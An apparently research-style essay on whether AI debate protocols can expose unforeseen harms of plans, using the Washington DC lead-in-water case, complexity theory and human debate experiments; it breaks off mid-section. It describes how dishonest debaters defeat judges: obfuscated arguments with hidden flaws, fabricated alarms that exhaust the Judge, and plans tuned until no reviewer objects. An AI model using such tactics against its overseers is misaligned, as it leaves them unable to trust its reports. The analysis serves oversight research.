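In their worked example, the debate is about whether one claim in the finished research paper is true, namely that a certain statistical assumption is justified. The Proposer splits this into subclaims, one for each of several published studies, that the study is correct and supports the assumption. The combining rule is a majority vote. A researcher who had hidden a hundred failed analyses could win this debate honestly, because the hidden analyses have no bearing on whether the assumption is justified.

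Somebody could debate a broader claim, such as "this project meets every requirement that its sponsor would endorse". That claim may well have a right answer, but to defend it, the Proposer would have to split it into particular requirements and again show that the list was complete.

Neither Li and colleagues' protocol nor the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the Critic a way to say that the Proposer left something out. In the first, the Critic can object that a split is too sensitive to small errors, or choose one of the Proposer's subclaims for further debate. In the second, it assigns probabilities to subclaims that the Proposer has chosen. The free-form debates that Irving and colleagues described in 2018 let a debater point out such omissions, which is how the passport came up in the debate about a holiday. Later protocols gained much of their precision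 by restricting what a debater may say.

A Critic can avoid the restriction by going first, as the plan's Critic did in the debate about lead. If the organisers always let the Critic go first, it could raise any harm. They would still need to ask it a question that did not name the harm.

### A question with a 200-bit limit

The best reply to these difficulties is to make the question well posed by stipulation. Nobody has to settle what a consequence is or where the list of areas ends. The organisers can ask:

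*Is there a causal account, at most 200 bits long, that the Judge would call a serious harm after full reflection?*

They can write the other choices into the question too. For the chloramine plan, they could specify harms to the District's residents before the end of 2010 that would not have occurred if the Aqueduct had stayed on free chlorine. If *J*(*P*, *w*) = 1 means that the Judge would accept the account *w* as a serious harm of plan *P*, the language is:

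*P* ∈ *L*<sub>200</sub> if and only if there is a *w* of at most 200 bits for which *J*(*P*, *w*) = 1

This is an ordinary existential question. It has the same form as the definition of a witness, with the account as the witness, and it does not mention lead. It has one right answer for each plan, provided that the Judge's verdict after full reflection is definite.

The candidates are also now limited to strings of at most 200 bits. There are about 3 × 10<sup>60</sup> of these, and the organisers know exactly which strings they are. A debater can split the question into accounts that begin with 0 and accounts that begin with 1. The answer is yes if either group contains an account that passes, and anyone can see that the two groups include every account. If the debaters keep splitting, they end with a single account, which they can put to the Judge.

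The same splitting can also find the harm. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would use this standard technique to extend their results to search problems. If the answer is yes, the organisers ask whether some passing account begins with 1, then fix that bit and ask about the next. After about 200 questions they have the whole account. Somebody has to write only the first question, since the others follow mechanically. How much work a debater would need to do to answer the questions is a separate matter from whether they make sense.

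The theorem on prover-estimator debate also requires that both a yes and a no have a proof the Judge can check. A yes to the 200-bit question has such a proof if the Judge can check the account. A no can, in general, be proved only by checking every possible account.

So the stipulated version of "what else will this plan do?" is a formal question. It covers a good part of what people want to know, but it leaves out some harms.

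### Harms that do not fit in 200 bits

In the usual computer encoding, at eight bits per character, 200 bits can hold 25 characters, enough for "Chloramine releases lead", which has 24. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit of information per letter, so a very efficient code might fit a sentence or two. The twelve-step argument about lead has about 800 characters and would need several times the limit even with such a code.

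The question stays well posed if the organisers raise the limit to 1,000 or 10,000 bits. They could also apply the limit only to the statement of the harm and let the Critic argue for it at any length. But then whether a single account is true is no longer a leaf question, because the Judge needs a further debate to decide it. Either way, the organisers have to settle on the code beforehand, since an account that fits the limit in one code may exceed it in another.

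Some harms would take too long to describe within any reasonable limit. A plan might cause a thousand small injuries, none serious alone, with no common cause that would allow a short description. Or a harm might occur only under a long list of conditions. Very vague descriptions create the opposite problem. "Something bad happens to pipes" would fit easily into an efficient code, and a Judge who knew everything about the District might accept it. The organisers would have to require enough detail for a Judge to check.

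### Harms the Judge would not recognise

"Full reflection" in the stipulated question has to include taking samples and running experiments, which the formal models allow. Otherwise, a Judge in October 2000 could have reflected for years without learning what the crust in the pipes was made of. But the actual Judge in a debate reaches a verdict much faster than the imagined Judge who reflects fully, and the theorems apply only if their verdicts agree.

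This definition excludes any harm that the Judge would fail to recognise even after full reflection. If a plan's only harms are of this kind, the right answer is "no", and a debate that works perfectly will return that answer.

It is hard to say how common such harms are, but AI systems could make them more common. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers optimise AI agents, the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that AI systems may produce arguments that people cannot evaluate. They are writing about research, but a plan that an AI system has revised until no reviewer objects could go wrong in the same way.

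Past experiments may also have overstated how well human judges will perform. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods had seemed to succeed. They found that the human evaluators knew things the AI models did not, which had probably contributed to the good results. Human evaluators have less of this advantage as models improve.

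*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a partial remedy for mistakes that people make consistently. It assumes that human answers are wrong for at most a small fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. The Critic may then pick any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the distribution and rewrite the Oracle's answers to them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the Proposer can win exactly when it has an argument that holds up under any such rewriting.

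For side effects, a lot depends on which debater has to survive the errors:

- If the plan's Critic defends the claim about lead, its opponent can rewrite the answer to step 7. The twelve-step argument then fails, because every step has to hold. The Critic would need several independent lines of evidence.
- If the plan's Proposer defends the no-harm claim, the Critic can change one answer from "not a serious harm" to "a serious harm" and win. This errs on the side of safety, but it would defeat harmless plans too.

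A reader of Irving's post raised the related objection that the questions bearing on any one claim may be such a small share of all questions that the Critic could rewrite the answers to all of them. Someone else in the discussion suggested choosing ε by trial, raising it until the method stops making progress on useful work and then lowering it a little. That would make the method usable, but it wouldn't show that people are wrong so rarely.

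Irving sees a difficulty with μ, which is that people may be right about nearly all the questions they normally face and still be wrong about most of the strange ones that trained debaters steer towards. Questions about unforeseen harms are likely to be strange. Before the switch, few water engineers would have had reason to ask whether years of heavy chlorination had left lead dioxide in the pipes. Irving's remedy deals only with wrong answers, so it doesn't help with a question that neither debater asks.

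### Whether rivals raise what the Judge did not ask about

The remaining hope is that competition will bring out what is missing. Economists have studied this for decades, usually in the context of buyers and sellers. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examined the common belief that rivals trying to influence a decision-maker with verifiable information will together reveal everything relevant.

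They found that a decision-maker who is well informed and strategically sophisticated may not need rivals. Suppose a utility knows that the lead level in its water is 10, 20, 30 or 40 micrograms per litre, and can either prove the figure or say nothing. A Judge who considers all four equally likely would take silence to mean an average of 25, so a utility with 10 or 20 would publish its figure. The Judge would then take silence to mean 30 or 40, an average of 35, so a utility with 30 would publish too, leaving only a utility with 40 silent. Economists call this *unravelling*, and it happens because the Judge knows what information to expect and is suspicious when it is missing.

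Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not enough in general if the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed. But when the rivals' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can make up for the decision-maker's lack of knowledge and sophistication, because any wrong decision then hurts somebody who can prove that it is wrong.

This result is encouraging for debate, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If the plan's Critic has evidence of lead dioxide in the pipes, the Judge doesn't need to have heard of lead dioxide, because the Critic gains by explaining it. But the result is about revealing information the rivals already have, and it does not show that competition leads either of them to discover anything new.

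Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021), in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, study what happens when a player has no conception of some possibility, as opposed to thinking it unlikely. They assume cautious players, who never rule out a strategy that an opponent might still reasonably choose. Their analysis predicts the same complete disclosure as Milgrom and Roberts when players are fully aware, but unravelling can fail when they are not.

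Washington offers an example of each situation. When the utility left samples out of its lead figure for the year to June 2001, a sceptic who knew other samples existed could have demanded to see them. In October 2000, a Judge who had never heard of lead dioxide crusts would have had no reason to be suspicious when nobody mentioned them. A rival could have fixed this by mentioning the crusts, but only if the rival knew about them.

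Kovařík and Carey come closest to modelling an actual AI debate. In what they call *feature debate*, a long list of features describes the world completely, and the question is about some function of them. Both debaters see the whole world before the debate starts, then take turns revealing one feature at a time. After each has revealed *N* features, the Judge states a final belief. The Judge knows in advance how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on every feature revealed, but ignores that the debaters choose what to reveal.

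If the answer depends on at most *N* features, the debate always reaches the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as the scale allows. The no-harm claim fits this model neatly if each feature records whether one area is free of serious harm:

- If the plan does harm in some area, the Critic reveals that area, and one argument settles the debate.
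- If the plan is harmless, its Proposer may have to reveal every area. In the worst case that Kovařík and Carey construct, the Judge starts out so sceptical that a single unexamined area is enough to make a harmless plan look harmful.

In the model, rivalry can also produce false alarms. A debater can reveal an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The Judge's confidence then falls sharply, and the opponent has to use a turn to reveal the solution. The exchange about the passport followed this pattern. Kovařík and Carey show that a debater can do this repeatedly and that some problems take several turns to explain away, so a dishonest Critic could exhaust the Judge's patience before the Proposer had finished answering.

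Short debates are more accurate when everyone knows how much each feature can matter. In a variant where each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, Kovařík and Carey assume that each feature is half as important as the one before. The error is then at most *L*/2<sup>⌊√*N*⌋</sup>, where *L* is the largest difference the features can make and the brackets mean rounding down. With 100 arguments on each side, this bound is about a thousandth of *L*. But someone has to rank the features first, and in October 2000 the mineral form of the pipe crust would have been far down the list.

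In feature debate, competing debaters reveal harms that the Judge never asked about. This is possible because the Judge has a complete list of features and the debaters know the value of each one. Kovařík and Carey suggest relaxing these assumptions, for example by letting debaters see only part of the world or having the Judge start with mistaken beliefs. If the Judge initially gave a lead dioxide crust zero probability, ordinary updating could never raise that probability, and the Judge would need a new model of the pipes before any evidence could help.

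Rivals who each see only part of the world can catch what the other misses if they see different parts, but two AI debaters may miss the same things. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI systems often share weights, data and training methods, which can make their mistakes more alike than those of different people. Two copies of one model can both overlook the same harm, even if their interests in the debate are completely opposed.

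## Checking a named harm and finding an unnamed one

If the organisers accept the 200-bit question, despite the harms it leaves out, the theorems can apply, because the question has one right answer for each plan. Their guarantee depends on whether the honest debater has a winning strategy that it can carry out. The debater needs only one good account of a harm to defend a yes, but to defend a no it has to be right about every possible account.

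### One account against all of them

NP is the class of questions whose yes answers have witnesses that a computer can check in polynomial time. When the checking procedure *M* may also consult the Oracle, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow, the class is NP<sup>*O*</sup>. The class coNP<sup>*O*</sup> contains the opposite questions, for which a yes means that every candidate fails:

*x* ∈ *L* if and only if *M*<sup>*O*</sup>(*x*, *w*) = 0 for every *w*

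"Does this plan have a serious harm that fits in 200 bits?" belongs to NP<sup>*O*</sup>, provided that the Judge can check an account in polynomial time. "Is this plan free of such harms?" belongs to coNP<sup>*O*</sup>. (Strictly speaking, these classes describe how work grows with the length of the question, so the limit on accounts should grow with the length of the plan. With a fixed limit, a computer could try every account in a fixed time, but there would still be about 3 × 10<sup>60</sup> of them.)

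The standard example of an NP question is whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why an AI system can prove a yes to a person who could not have found the answer. The system only has to show a choice that works. If the formula has 200 variables, a no means that all 2<sup>200</sup> choices fail. That is sometimes easy to prove, for instance when the formula requires one variable to be both true and false. But nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every formula that can't be made true, and most complexity theorists believe there is none.

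The claims about a plan differ in the same way. The twelve-step argument about lead is enough to prove that the switch to chloramine does harm. To prove that the switch does no harm, somebody would have to rule out that argument and every other argument for harm. A single fact can rule out many of them. For example, if a town has no lead in its plumbing, every argument that the switch releases lead from the pipes fails. But somebody would still have to find facts that rule out all the remaining arguments.

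### What the witness theorems guarantee

Theorems 7.1 and 7.2 in the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues cover debates in which one side supplies a witness. The debater arguing for yes begins by writing out the witness, *w*. Both sides then follow one of the earlier protocols, using *M* to check *w*. Theorem 7.1 applies when the Oracle always gives the same answer to the same query. The Judge again needs only a constant number of Oracle queries, and the honest side always wins. Theorem 7.2 allows the Oracle's answers to vary, and it requires the same resources and gives the same three-fifths guarantee as Theorem 6.2.

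Brown-Cohen and colleagues again use caffeine and learning as their example. This time the researcher only asks whether caffeine helps students learn, without writing instructions for the meta-analysis. The Proposer has to devise the instructions, justify each one and carry them out. The instructions and their justification are the witness. *M* is now a more general procedure for checking that every instruction is clearly justified and then executing them.

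In a debate about harm, it is the plan's Critic who says yes, so it has to supply the account. The proof again has two cases:

- If the plan has a harm and the Critic has an account that passes, the Critic writes it down with a correct record of the check. It wins whichever step the plan's Proposer disputes.
- If the plan has no harm, any account that the Critic writes down will fail the check, and the Proposer can find the false step in the Critic's record by repeating the check on that one account.

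The second case is good news for anyone defending a harmless plan. The no-harm claim concerns some 10<sup>60</sup> accounts, but the Proposer has to refute only the one that the Critic puts forward. (This assumes that the check is short enough to repeat. Arguments whose flaws neither side can locate are a separate problem.)

The first case depends on a condition in the theorems, which guarantee that honest debaters can work in polynomial time "given a witness *w*". The running time *T* covers checking the account but not finding one. So the theorems guarantee that a Critic who knows about the lead can convince the Judge, but they don't cover how the Critic would learn about it.

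The condition is reasonable for the use Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind, in which an AI system proposes a plan and argues that the plan will achieve its purpose. The system wrote the plan, so it already has that part of the witness, but nobody has the witness for the plan's side effects.

If harmlessness were made part of the purpose to get around this, the Proposer would claim that there is a plan that lowers by-products and for which every account of a harm fails. This claim has the form "there is … for all …", which corresponds to a two-turn debate in Irving and colleagues' hierarchy. The witness theorems cover only "there is" claims, but they would still apply if the Proposer could attach a proof of harmlessness short enough to check step by step. In October 2000, an engineer could have written something that looked like such a proof, using the standard theory that lead pipes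 carry Pb(II) crusts, and a Judge who trusted the same theory would have accepted it.

### Four ways a debate about harm can go

The table shows what happens depending on whether a plan has a harm of the stipulated kind and whether its Critic names one. In each case, the other side is honest and the Oracle is reliable.

| Does the plan have a harm? | What the plan's Critic does | Verdict | Do the witness theorems cover it? |
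|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Names it and gives an account that passes | Harmful, which is right | Yes |
| No | Names one anyway | Not shown to be harmful, which is right | Yes |
| No | Stays silent | Not shown to be harmful, which is right | Yes, trivially |
| Yes | Stays silent | Not shown to be harmful, which is wrong | No |

The theorems cover three of the four cases. But when the Critic stays silent, the Judge sees the same plan and the same empty record whether or not there is a harm. The Judge therefore cannot tell the last row, which describes Washington in October 2000, from the row above it.

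If the Critic names the wrong harm, the Judge may learn nothing about the real one. Suppose the Critic had argued that chloramine would spoil the taste of the water, and the Proposer had shown that residents would not notice. The Judge would have correctly rejected that account and learned nothing about lead. With a fixed Oracle, a verdict of "harmful" is always right, because no false account can win against an honest Proposer. A verdict of "not harmful" means only that the Critic did not produce an account that passed.

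### What a Critic's silence is worth

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocols, users can reasonably trust the Proposer's output unless the Critic points out a flaw. The Critic can check the Proposer's whole record, so if an honest Critic finds no flaw, the record is correct.

Irving and colleagues describe a game in which silence is informative for a similar reason. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each tries to convince a Judge, who can't see it, which animal it shows. Each may reveal one pixel. If the first player falsely says that a certain pixel is green, the second can win by revealing it. So a second player who leaves the pixel hidden in effect admits that the claim is true.

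In both examples, the silent party had something definite to examine and could examine all of it. But a Critic that is silent about a plan's side effects may have considered any number of accounts without considering any of the right ones. Irving and colleagues have a debater resign when it no longer believes it can change the Judge's mind, so a Critic that has never heard of lead dioxide would resign in good faith.

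How much the Judge should read into silence depends on how often the Critic finds harms that exist. Let *p* be the probability that the plan has a harm, before the debate, and let *d* be the probability that the Critic finds it if so. Assume also that false accounts always lose, as Theorem 7.1 guarantees, and count a Critic whose only account has failed as silent. Then Bayes' rule gives

Pr(harm | silence) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

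Suppose that 300 out of every 1,000 plans have a harm, so that *p* is 0.3. A Critic that finds 60 percent of the harms exposes 180 and misses 120. It is also silent about the 700 harmless plans, so 120 of the 820 plans it lets through are harmful. Its silence therefore lowers the probability of harm from 0.3 to 0.146. A Critic that finds 95 percent misses only 15, and the probability after silence is 0.021. To get the probability below 0.01, the Critic would have to find nearly 98 percent.

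The Critic's silence is therefore evidence of safety, and strong evidence if the Critic is good enough. But the theorems give no information about *d*, so somebody has to measure it in experiments.

An average rate can also hide which kinds of harm the Critic misses. Suppose 200 of the 300 harms are of a familiar kind and the Critic finds 85 percent of them, while the other 100 are unfamiliar and it finds only 10 percent. It still finds 180 in all, but 90 of the 120 it misses are unfamiliar, and nobody else is likely to think of those either.

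### A Critic with unlimited time

Silence is conclusive under the theorem that Irving and colleagues proved in 2018, because the theorem assumes a Critic that plays perfectly and has unlimited computing power. Such a Critic can try every account of up to 200 bits. If any of them passes, the Critic will name it and win, so *d* is 1 and the probability of harm after silence is zero. The last row of the table then never occurs, so all four rows are covered.

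A real Critic could not search this way, because a computer checking a billion billion accounts every second would need about 10<sup>35</sup> years to check them all. Theorems 7.1 and 7.2 require much less of the Critic, which needs only polynomial time once it has an account, but they also guarantee less about what can be concluded when the Critic is silent.

Lechner and colleagues object more generally that a winning strategy may exist without anyone being able to find it. They doubt that any AI system, however advanced, will solve the hardest cases of NP problems. When a system seems to do so, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes, they think it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

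A Critic might have the same advantage with plans. The harms of a water treatment plan follow patterns, so somebody who knows corrosion chemistry can ignore almost all of the 10<sup>60</sup> strings and consider the few hundred reactions that could matter. But learning helps most with harms that resemble known ones. A Critic trained on what water engineers had written by October 2000 would have learned a lot about lead in pipes, but most of it would have rested on the theory that the crusts were Pb(II).

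### Admitting ignorance

A Critic could also say it doesn't know whether the plan is harmful. Irving and colleagues suggest that the Judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and can show that it is justified. They imagine a game that may be too long to finish within the debate. One debater says that a hundred moves won't settle it, and proves this by lasting a hundred moves without losing.

In October 2000, the plan's Critic might have said that nobody had examined the crust in the District's pipes, so nobody could predict how it would react to chloramine. The Judge could have confirmed this with a few telephone calls and ordered tests before the switch. The Critic could have raised this objection without knowing what the crust was made of, but it would have had to realise that the crust mattered, which was a large part of the discovery.

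A vaguer admission, such as "there may be harms that I have not thought of", is true of every plan. If it were enough to win, the Judge would never approve anything. Irving and colleagues recognise that debate is useless if debaters can always plead ignorance. They add that the opposite failure, in which a debater does not admit ignorance when it should, is harder to notice because its opponent may be unable to win by pointing this out.

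### Finding a harm bit by bit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues remark that their results extend to search problems through what they call search-to-decision reductions. This seems to fully solve the problem of finding an unnamed harm, because a series of yes-or-no debates could then produce a description of the harm one bit at a time.

Take accounts of only three bits, and suppose that 101 is the only one that passes. The organisers hold four debates:

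1. Does any account pass? Yes.
2. Does any account that begins with 1 pass? Yes, so the first bit is 1.
3. Does any account that begins with 11 pass? No, so the second bit is 0.
4. Does 101 pass? Yes, and the search is over.

The no in the third debate means that accounts 110 and 111 both fail. If accounts were 200 bits long, a no at the same point would mean that all 2<sup>198</sup> accounts with that beginning fail, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>59</sup>. A 200-bit account will typically contain about a hundred zeros, and the organisers get each zero from a no. Each no is a no-harm claim restricted to accounts that begin with particular bits. The witness theorems give the Judge no more reason to trust it than to trust the Critic's silence about the whole plan.

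The organisers could try to avoid these answers by asking whether the next bit can be 0 whenever the right bit is 0, but in a debate with a witness, the reduction would still only find accounts that somebody already has. In the example, they would ask whether any account that begins with 10 passes, and a Critic that had the account could prove that one does. That Critic could also have shown the Judge the whole account in the first debate. A Critic without the account could not have proved its case even in that debate.

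The remark is still correct in its original setting, a passage before the theorems where Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss procedures that decide a question without a witness. With a practical procedure for deciding whether any harm begins with a given string of bits, the debaters could find the harm by running it 200 times. Nobody has such a procedure for side effects. Trying every account would work in principle, but *T* would then be at least 10<sup>60</sup> and the honest debaters would never finish.

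Whether a mistake is noticed also depends on where it occurs. If the first answer is a correct yes and a later no is wrong, the search ends with an account that fails the check, so the organisers know something went wrong. If the first answer is a wrong no, the search never starts, and nothing reveals the mistake.

When the Oracle's answers vary, the organisers need to hold more debates, because an honest debater may win only three in five. At that rate, the chance of getting 200 right answers in a row is practically zero. The organisers can hold each debate about 400 times and take the majority verdict, which by a standard bound keeps the risk of any mistake in the 200 answers below one in ten. This takes 80,000 debates, which is a lot but feasible with AI debaters, so it isn't the main obstacle.

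### Knowing that there is a harm without being able to name it

The bit-by-bit method requires answers to narrower questions, about accounts that begin in a certain way. A debater that can reliably say whether a plan is harmful might be unable to answer them. In *A Complexity Theory for Hard Enumeration Problems*, Creignou, Kröll and colleagues (2016) call a problem *self-reducible* if answers to the overall question are always enough to work out the narrower ones. Many well-known problems have this property, including deciding whether a formula has a solution. To find out whether a formula has a solution in which the first variable is true, one can set that variable to true and ask whether the resulting shorter formula has a solution.

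Bellare and Goldwasser (1992), in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, asked whether being able to decide a question in NP is always enough to find a witness efficiently. Complexity theorists already knew that it is for NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP. Bellare and Goldwasser showed that it isn't for some other problems in NP, assuming that some questions can't be answered in double-exponential time even though their witnesses can be checked in that time. This assumption implies that P and NP are different, but Bellare and Goldwasser leave open whether P ≠ NP alone would be enough.

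Bellare and Goldwasser's proof uses a language in which only about log *n* of all the questions of up to *n* bits could have the answer yes, and it is easy to tell which these are. Suppose that some fast method could find witnesses by asking an oracle for yes-or-no answers about this language. The method could fill in no for almost all of the answers without asking, and try both possibilities for the few that remain. With 20 uncertain answers there are about a million combinations, which is manageable. If any combination led to a witness, the answer to the original question would be yes, and otherwise it would be no. The method would then decide the language quickly without an oracle, which is impossible for the language they chose, so no such method exists.

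They also give a more natural candidate, the question of whether a number *x* leaves the same remainder as some perfect square when divided by *N*. For example, 2 does when *N* is 7, because 3 squared is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. Here 3 is the witness. In general, all the known ways of proving a yes require the ability to factor *N*, and nobody knows whether being able to answer the question would let someone factor *N*. But in some cases, such as when *N* is the product of a fixed number of primes, someone who can answer the question can also prove a yes by exchanging messages with the person who checks the proof.

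Organisers of a debate can avoid the theorem's limit by asking the narrower questions directly, if the debaters can answer them. The theorem matters more for debaters that are good only at the overall verdict. An AI system that had studied thousands of past plans and their outcomes might correctly predict that a new one would go badly, without knowing how. It would lose a debate with a witness because it would have to begin by writing down an account of how the plan would fail, and the Judge would never hear a prediction that might have been worth investigating.

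### Listing harms until none is left

Someone who approves a plan usually wants to know about all of its serious harms, so after the Critic names one, the next question is whether there is another.

Researchers who study *enumeration*, the task of listing every solution to a problem, have a precise version of this question, which Strozecki (2021) calls AnotherSol in *Enumeration Complexity*. Given a question and a set of known solutions, the task is to produce a new solution or answer that the set is complete. For problems whose solutions are easy to check, this can be done in polynomial time exactly when the solutions can be listed in incremental polynomial time. That is, the time needed to produce the first *k* solutions is polynomial in *k* and in the length of the question, so later solutions can take longer to find than earlier ones.

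An efficient listing method, as Creignou and colleagues define it, must also detect within the time limit that no further solution exists. This second half of the task matters most for side effects. For a plan, it means claiming that there are no harms besides those listed. A Critic in October 2000 might have listed two known risks of chloramine, the danger to kidney patients on dialysis and the death of aquarium fish. The claim that there were no other serious harms would then have been false because of the lead, and the Judge could have checked it no better than a claim that there were no serious harms at all.

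Any method that efficiently lists all the harms can also be used to find out whether a partial list is complete. *The Complexity of Maximal Common Subsequence Enumeration* (2025), which deals with patterns shared by several strings of text, includes a short proof of this. The proof assumes only that the method's total running time is polynomial in the length of the question and the length of the complete list. Somebody with a partial list can calculate the longest the method could take if that list were complete, and run it for that long. If it stops, they can compare its output with their list. If it is still running, their list is missing a solution. Strozecki reports that efficient listing, in this sense, is possible for all problems with easily checked solutions if and only if P equals NP.

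Plans raise a further difficulty because enumeration theory treats any two different strings as different solutions. "Chloramine releases lead" and "Lead enters the tap water" would count as two solutions, so a Critic that had run out of discoveries could go on rephrasing the ones it had. To prevent this, the organisers would need a rule for when two accounts describe the same harm. A rule that requires very close similarity would let the list fill up with repetitions, but a looser one may exclude a real discovery. For example, it might count lead in the water of houses with lead service lines and lead from the brass fittings of other houses as one harm, even though replacing the service lines would remedy only the first.

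Organisers can stop asking whenever they run out of time or money. The Judge will by then have checked every harm on their list, and the planners can deal with each one. The claim that the list is complete would still need a separate proof.

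## Flaws that neither debater can locate

In a debate with a witness, an honest debater can refute a false account because it has time to repeat the whole check and find the step that fails. Many arguments are too long to check this way, so a debater can be certain that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. A dishonest opponent can exploit this.

### Debates about physics

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments that tested debate with people in place of AI systems. Barnes, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, discussed what she had learned from them in an interview with Filan (2021). The debaters argued over physics problems in front of judges who knew too little physics to solve them. The first judges, hired online, were often careless, so later judges had to answer all five critical reasoning questions on a test correctly and get at least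 one easy physics question wrong.

Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the researchers kept changing the rules to stop them. The researchers imposed a fixed format of claims and objections when debaters dodged questions, and added cross-examination when debaters used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. After all these changes, a dishonest debater could still often construct a long argument with a fatal error that its opponent could not find.

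Barnes and Christiano call an argument *obfuscated* when both debaters know that its conclusion is false but neither knows which few of its many steps are wrong. The honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

A dishonest debater can claim that a sound argument has a flaw neither side can locate, just as an honest debater can about an obfuscated one, and the Judge has trouble telling the two situations apart. Any step the Judge checks will be right in the sound argument and almost certainly right in the obfuscated one. The Judge can't identify the obfuscated argument by its length, because honest arguments can also be long and fail if a single step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments and had about 30 steps in each before they were halfway through. To favour the honest side on a single step, the Judge often had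 to be at least 99 percent sure of it, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

As far as Barnes and her colleagues could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. This evidence is informal, because they had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments. Barnes later said that the honest debaters might also have used the wrong tactics, since they could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

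### A recipe for hiding an error

Suppose that a debater has to defend a false claim, *F*. It picks another statement, *A*, that neither side can settle and that seems about as likely to be true as false. It then asserts that *A* is true, and that if *A* is true, then *F* is true. Together these assertions imply *F*. Because *F* is false, one of them must be wrong. It is the first if *A* is false, and the second if *A* is true.

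In October 2000, a debater could have defended the claim that the switch to chloramine would not raise lead levels by asserting that:

1. the crust in the District's pipes consists of Pb(II) compounds, and
2. if it does, the switch will not raise lead levels.

The mistake was in the first assertion. But an opponent who was somehow certain that lead levels would rise and had never seen inside the pipes would have known only that at least one of the two assertions was wrong.

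The debater can defend each assertion in the same way, which produces four assertions. Barnes and Christiano show that exactly one of them is false, and that each is equally likely to be false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 assertions, so an opponent who picks one at random has about one chance in a thousand of finding the mistake.

### Prime factors and areas of harm

A simpler example comes from arithmetic. If 91 were prime, dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, although the calculation does not produce its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and works quickly even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such numbers, and RSA encryption depends on this.

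A dishonest debater who claims that a large number *N* is prime can split the claim into subclaims that *N* has no factor in the first interval, none in the second, and so on up to the square root of *N*. If *N* is the product of two different primes, exactly one subclaim is false, because the smaller prime lies in one of the intervals. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, so both know that a subclaim is false. But the Critic has to choose which interval to dispute, and it can't choose reliably unless it can factor *N*.

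A debater can defend a no-harm claim in the same way. On the 200-bit question, the plan's Proposer can say that no account beginning with 000 passes, none beginning with 001 passes, and so on through 111. If the only account that passes is the one about lead, exactly one of these eight subclaims is false. The Critic must know how that account begins to dispute the right one, and after 67 such choices it would have spelled out the whole account. The same argument applies if the Proposer splits the claim by subject, saying there is no harm to taste, none to aquarium fish and none from the pipes, though it must then also show that the list of subjects is complete.

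The Miller–Rabin test can show that a large number is composite without finding a factor, so both debaters can know that a factor exists. Plans usually have no equivalent test. In October 2000, the Aqueduct had no quick way to show that its plan did harm without identifying the harm. A debater can expect at most weaker evidence of trouble, such as a resemblance to earlier plans that went badly.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the example with primes would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than running the test, so nobody should be reassured when a search finds none. A plan's Critic could similarly say that harms are hard to find, but that argument, like a general plea of ignorance, applies to nearly every plan.

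They also connect obfuscated arguments with the consequences of plans. If an AI system recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, they want it to report those consequences. They are concerned with cases where the system knows that people would object, and they set aside harms that result from incompetence. The D.C. case is outside the problem they were trying to solve if, as Jacobus said, the Aqueduct's managers did not know about the lead.

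### A Critic that only gives odds

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol in which the Critic only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true and no longer has to find the false step. In the paper's terms, the Critic is the estimator and the Proposer is the prover.

At the start, the Proposer answers the question, and the Critic states the probability that the right answer is yes. A trusted random device then draws a yes or a no with that probability, and the Proposer receives a small starting reward if the draw matches its answer. Each round then goes as follows:

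1. The Proposer says whether the Critic's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. The Proposer splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. The Critic takes the subclaims in order and gives a probability for each. After each one, the device draws a provisional answer with that probability, and the Critic can take the earlier draws into account.
4. The agreed rule combines the provisional answers into a yes or no for the current claim.
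5. The device compares this result with the Critic's earlier probability and pays the Proposer accordingly.
6. The Proposer picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

If the Critic's earlier probability was *p*, the Proposer's reward for the round is

*w* · *s* · (*z* − *p*)

Here *z* is 1 if the rule gives yes and 0 if it gives no, and *s* is 1 if the Proposer said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The weight *w* grows each round. The Critic loses whatever the Proposer gains. The last round has no further split, and the Judge's answer replaces *z*.

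The payments test whether the Critic's estimates are consistent. Suppose the Critic gives a claim a 20 percent chance of being true, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply that the rule outputs yes 90 percent of the time. A Proposer that said "too low" then gains 0.7*w* on average.

An honest Proposer beats a Critic that doubts a true claim. To stay consistent, the Critic has to keep doubting true subclaims until one reaches the Judge, who confirms it. If the Critic switches to honest probabilities before then, they conflict with what it said in the previous round. Either way, the Proposer gains more than it has lost so far, because later rounds carry more weight.

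### One false subclaim among ten

Suppose the Proposer is lying and hides the error well. It claims a plan does no harm in any of ten areas. One of these subclaims is false, but neither debater has any idea which.

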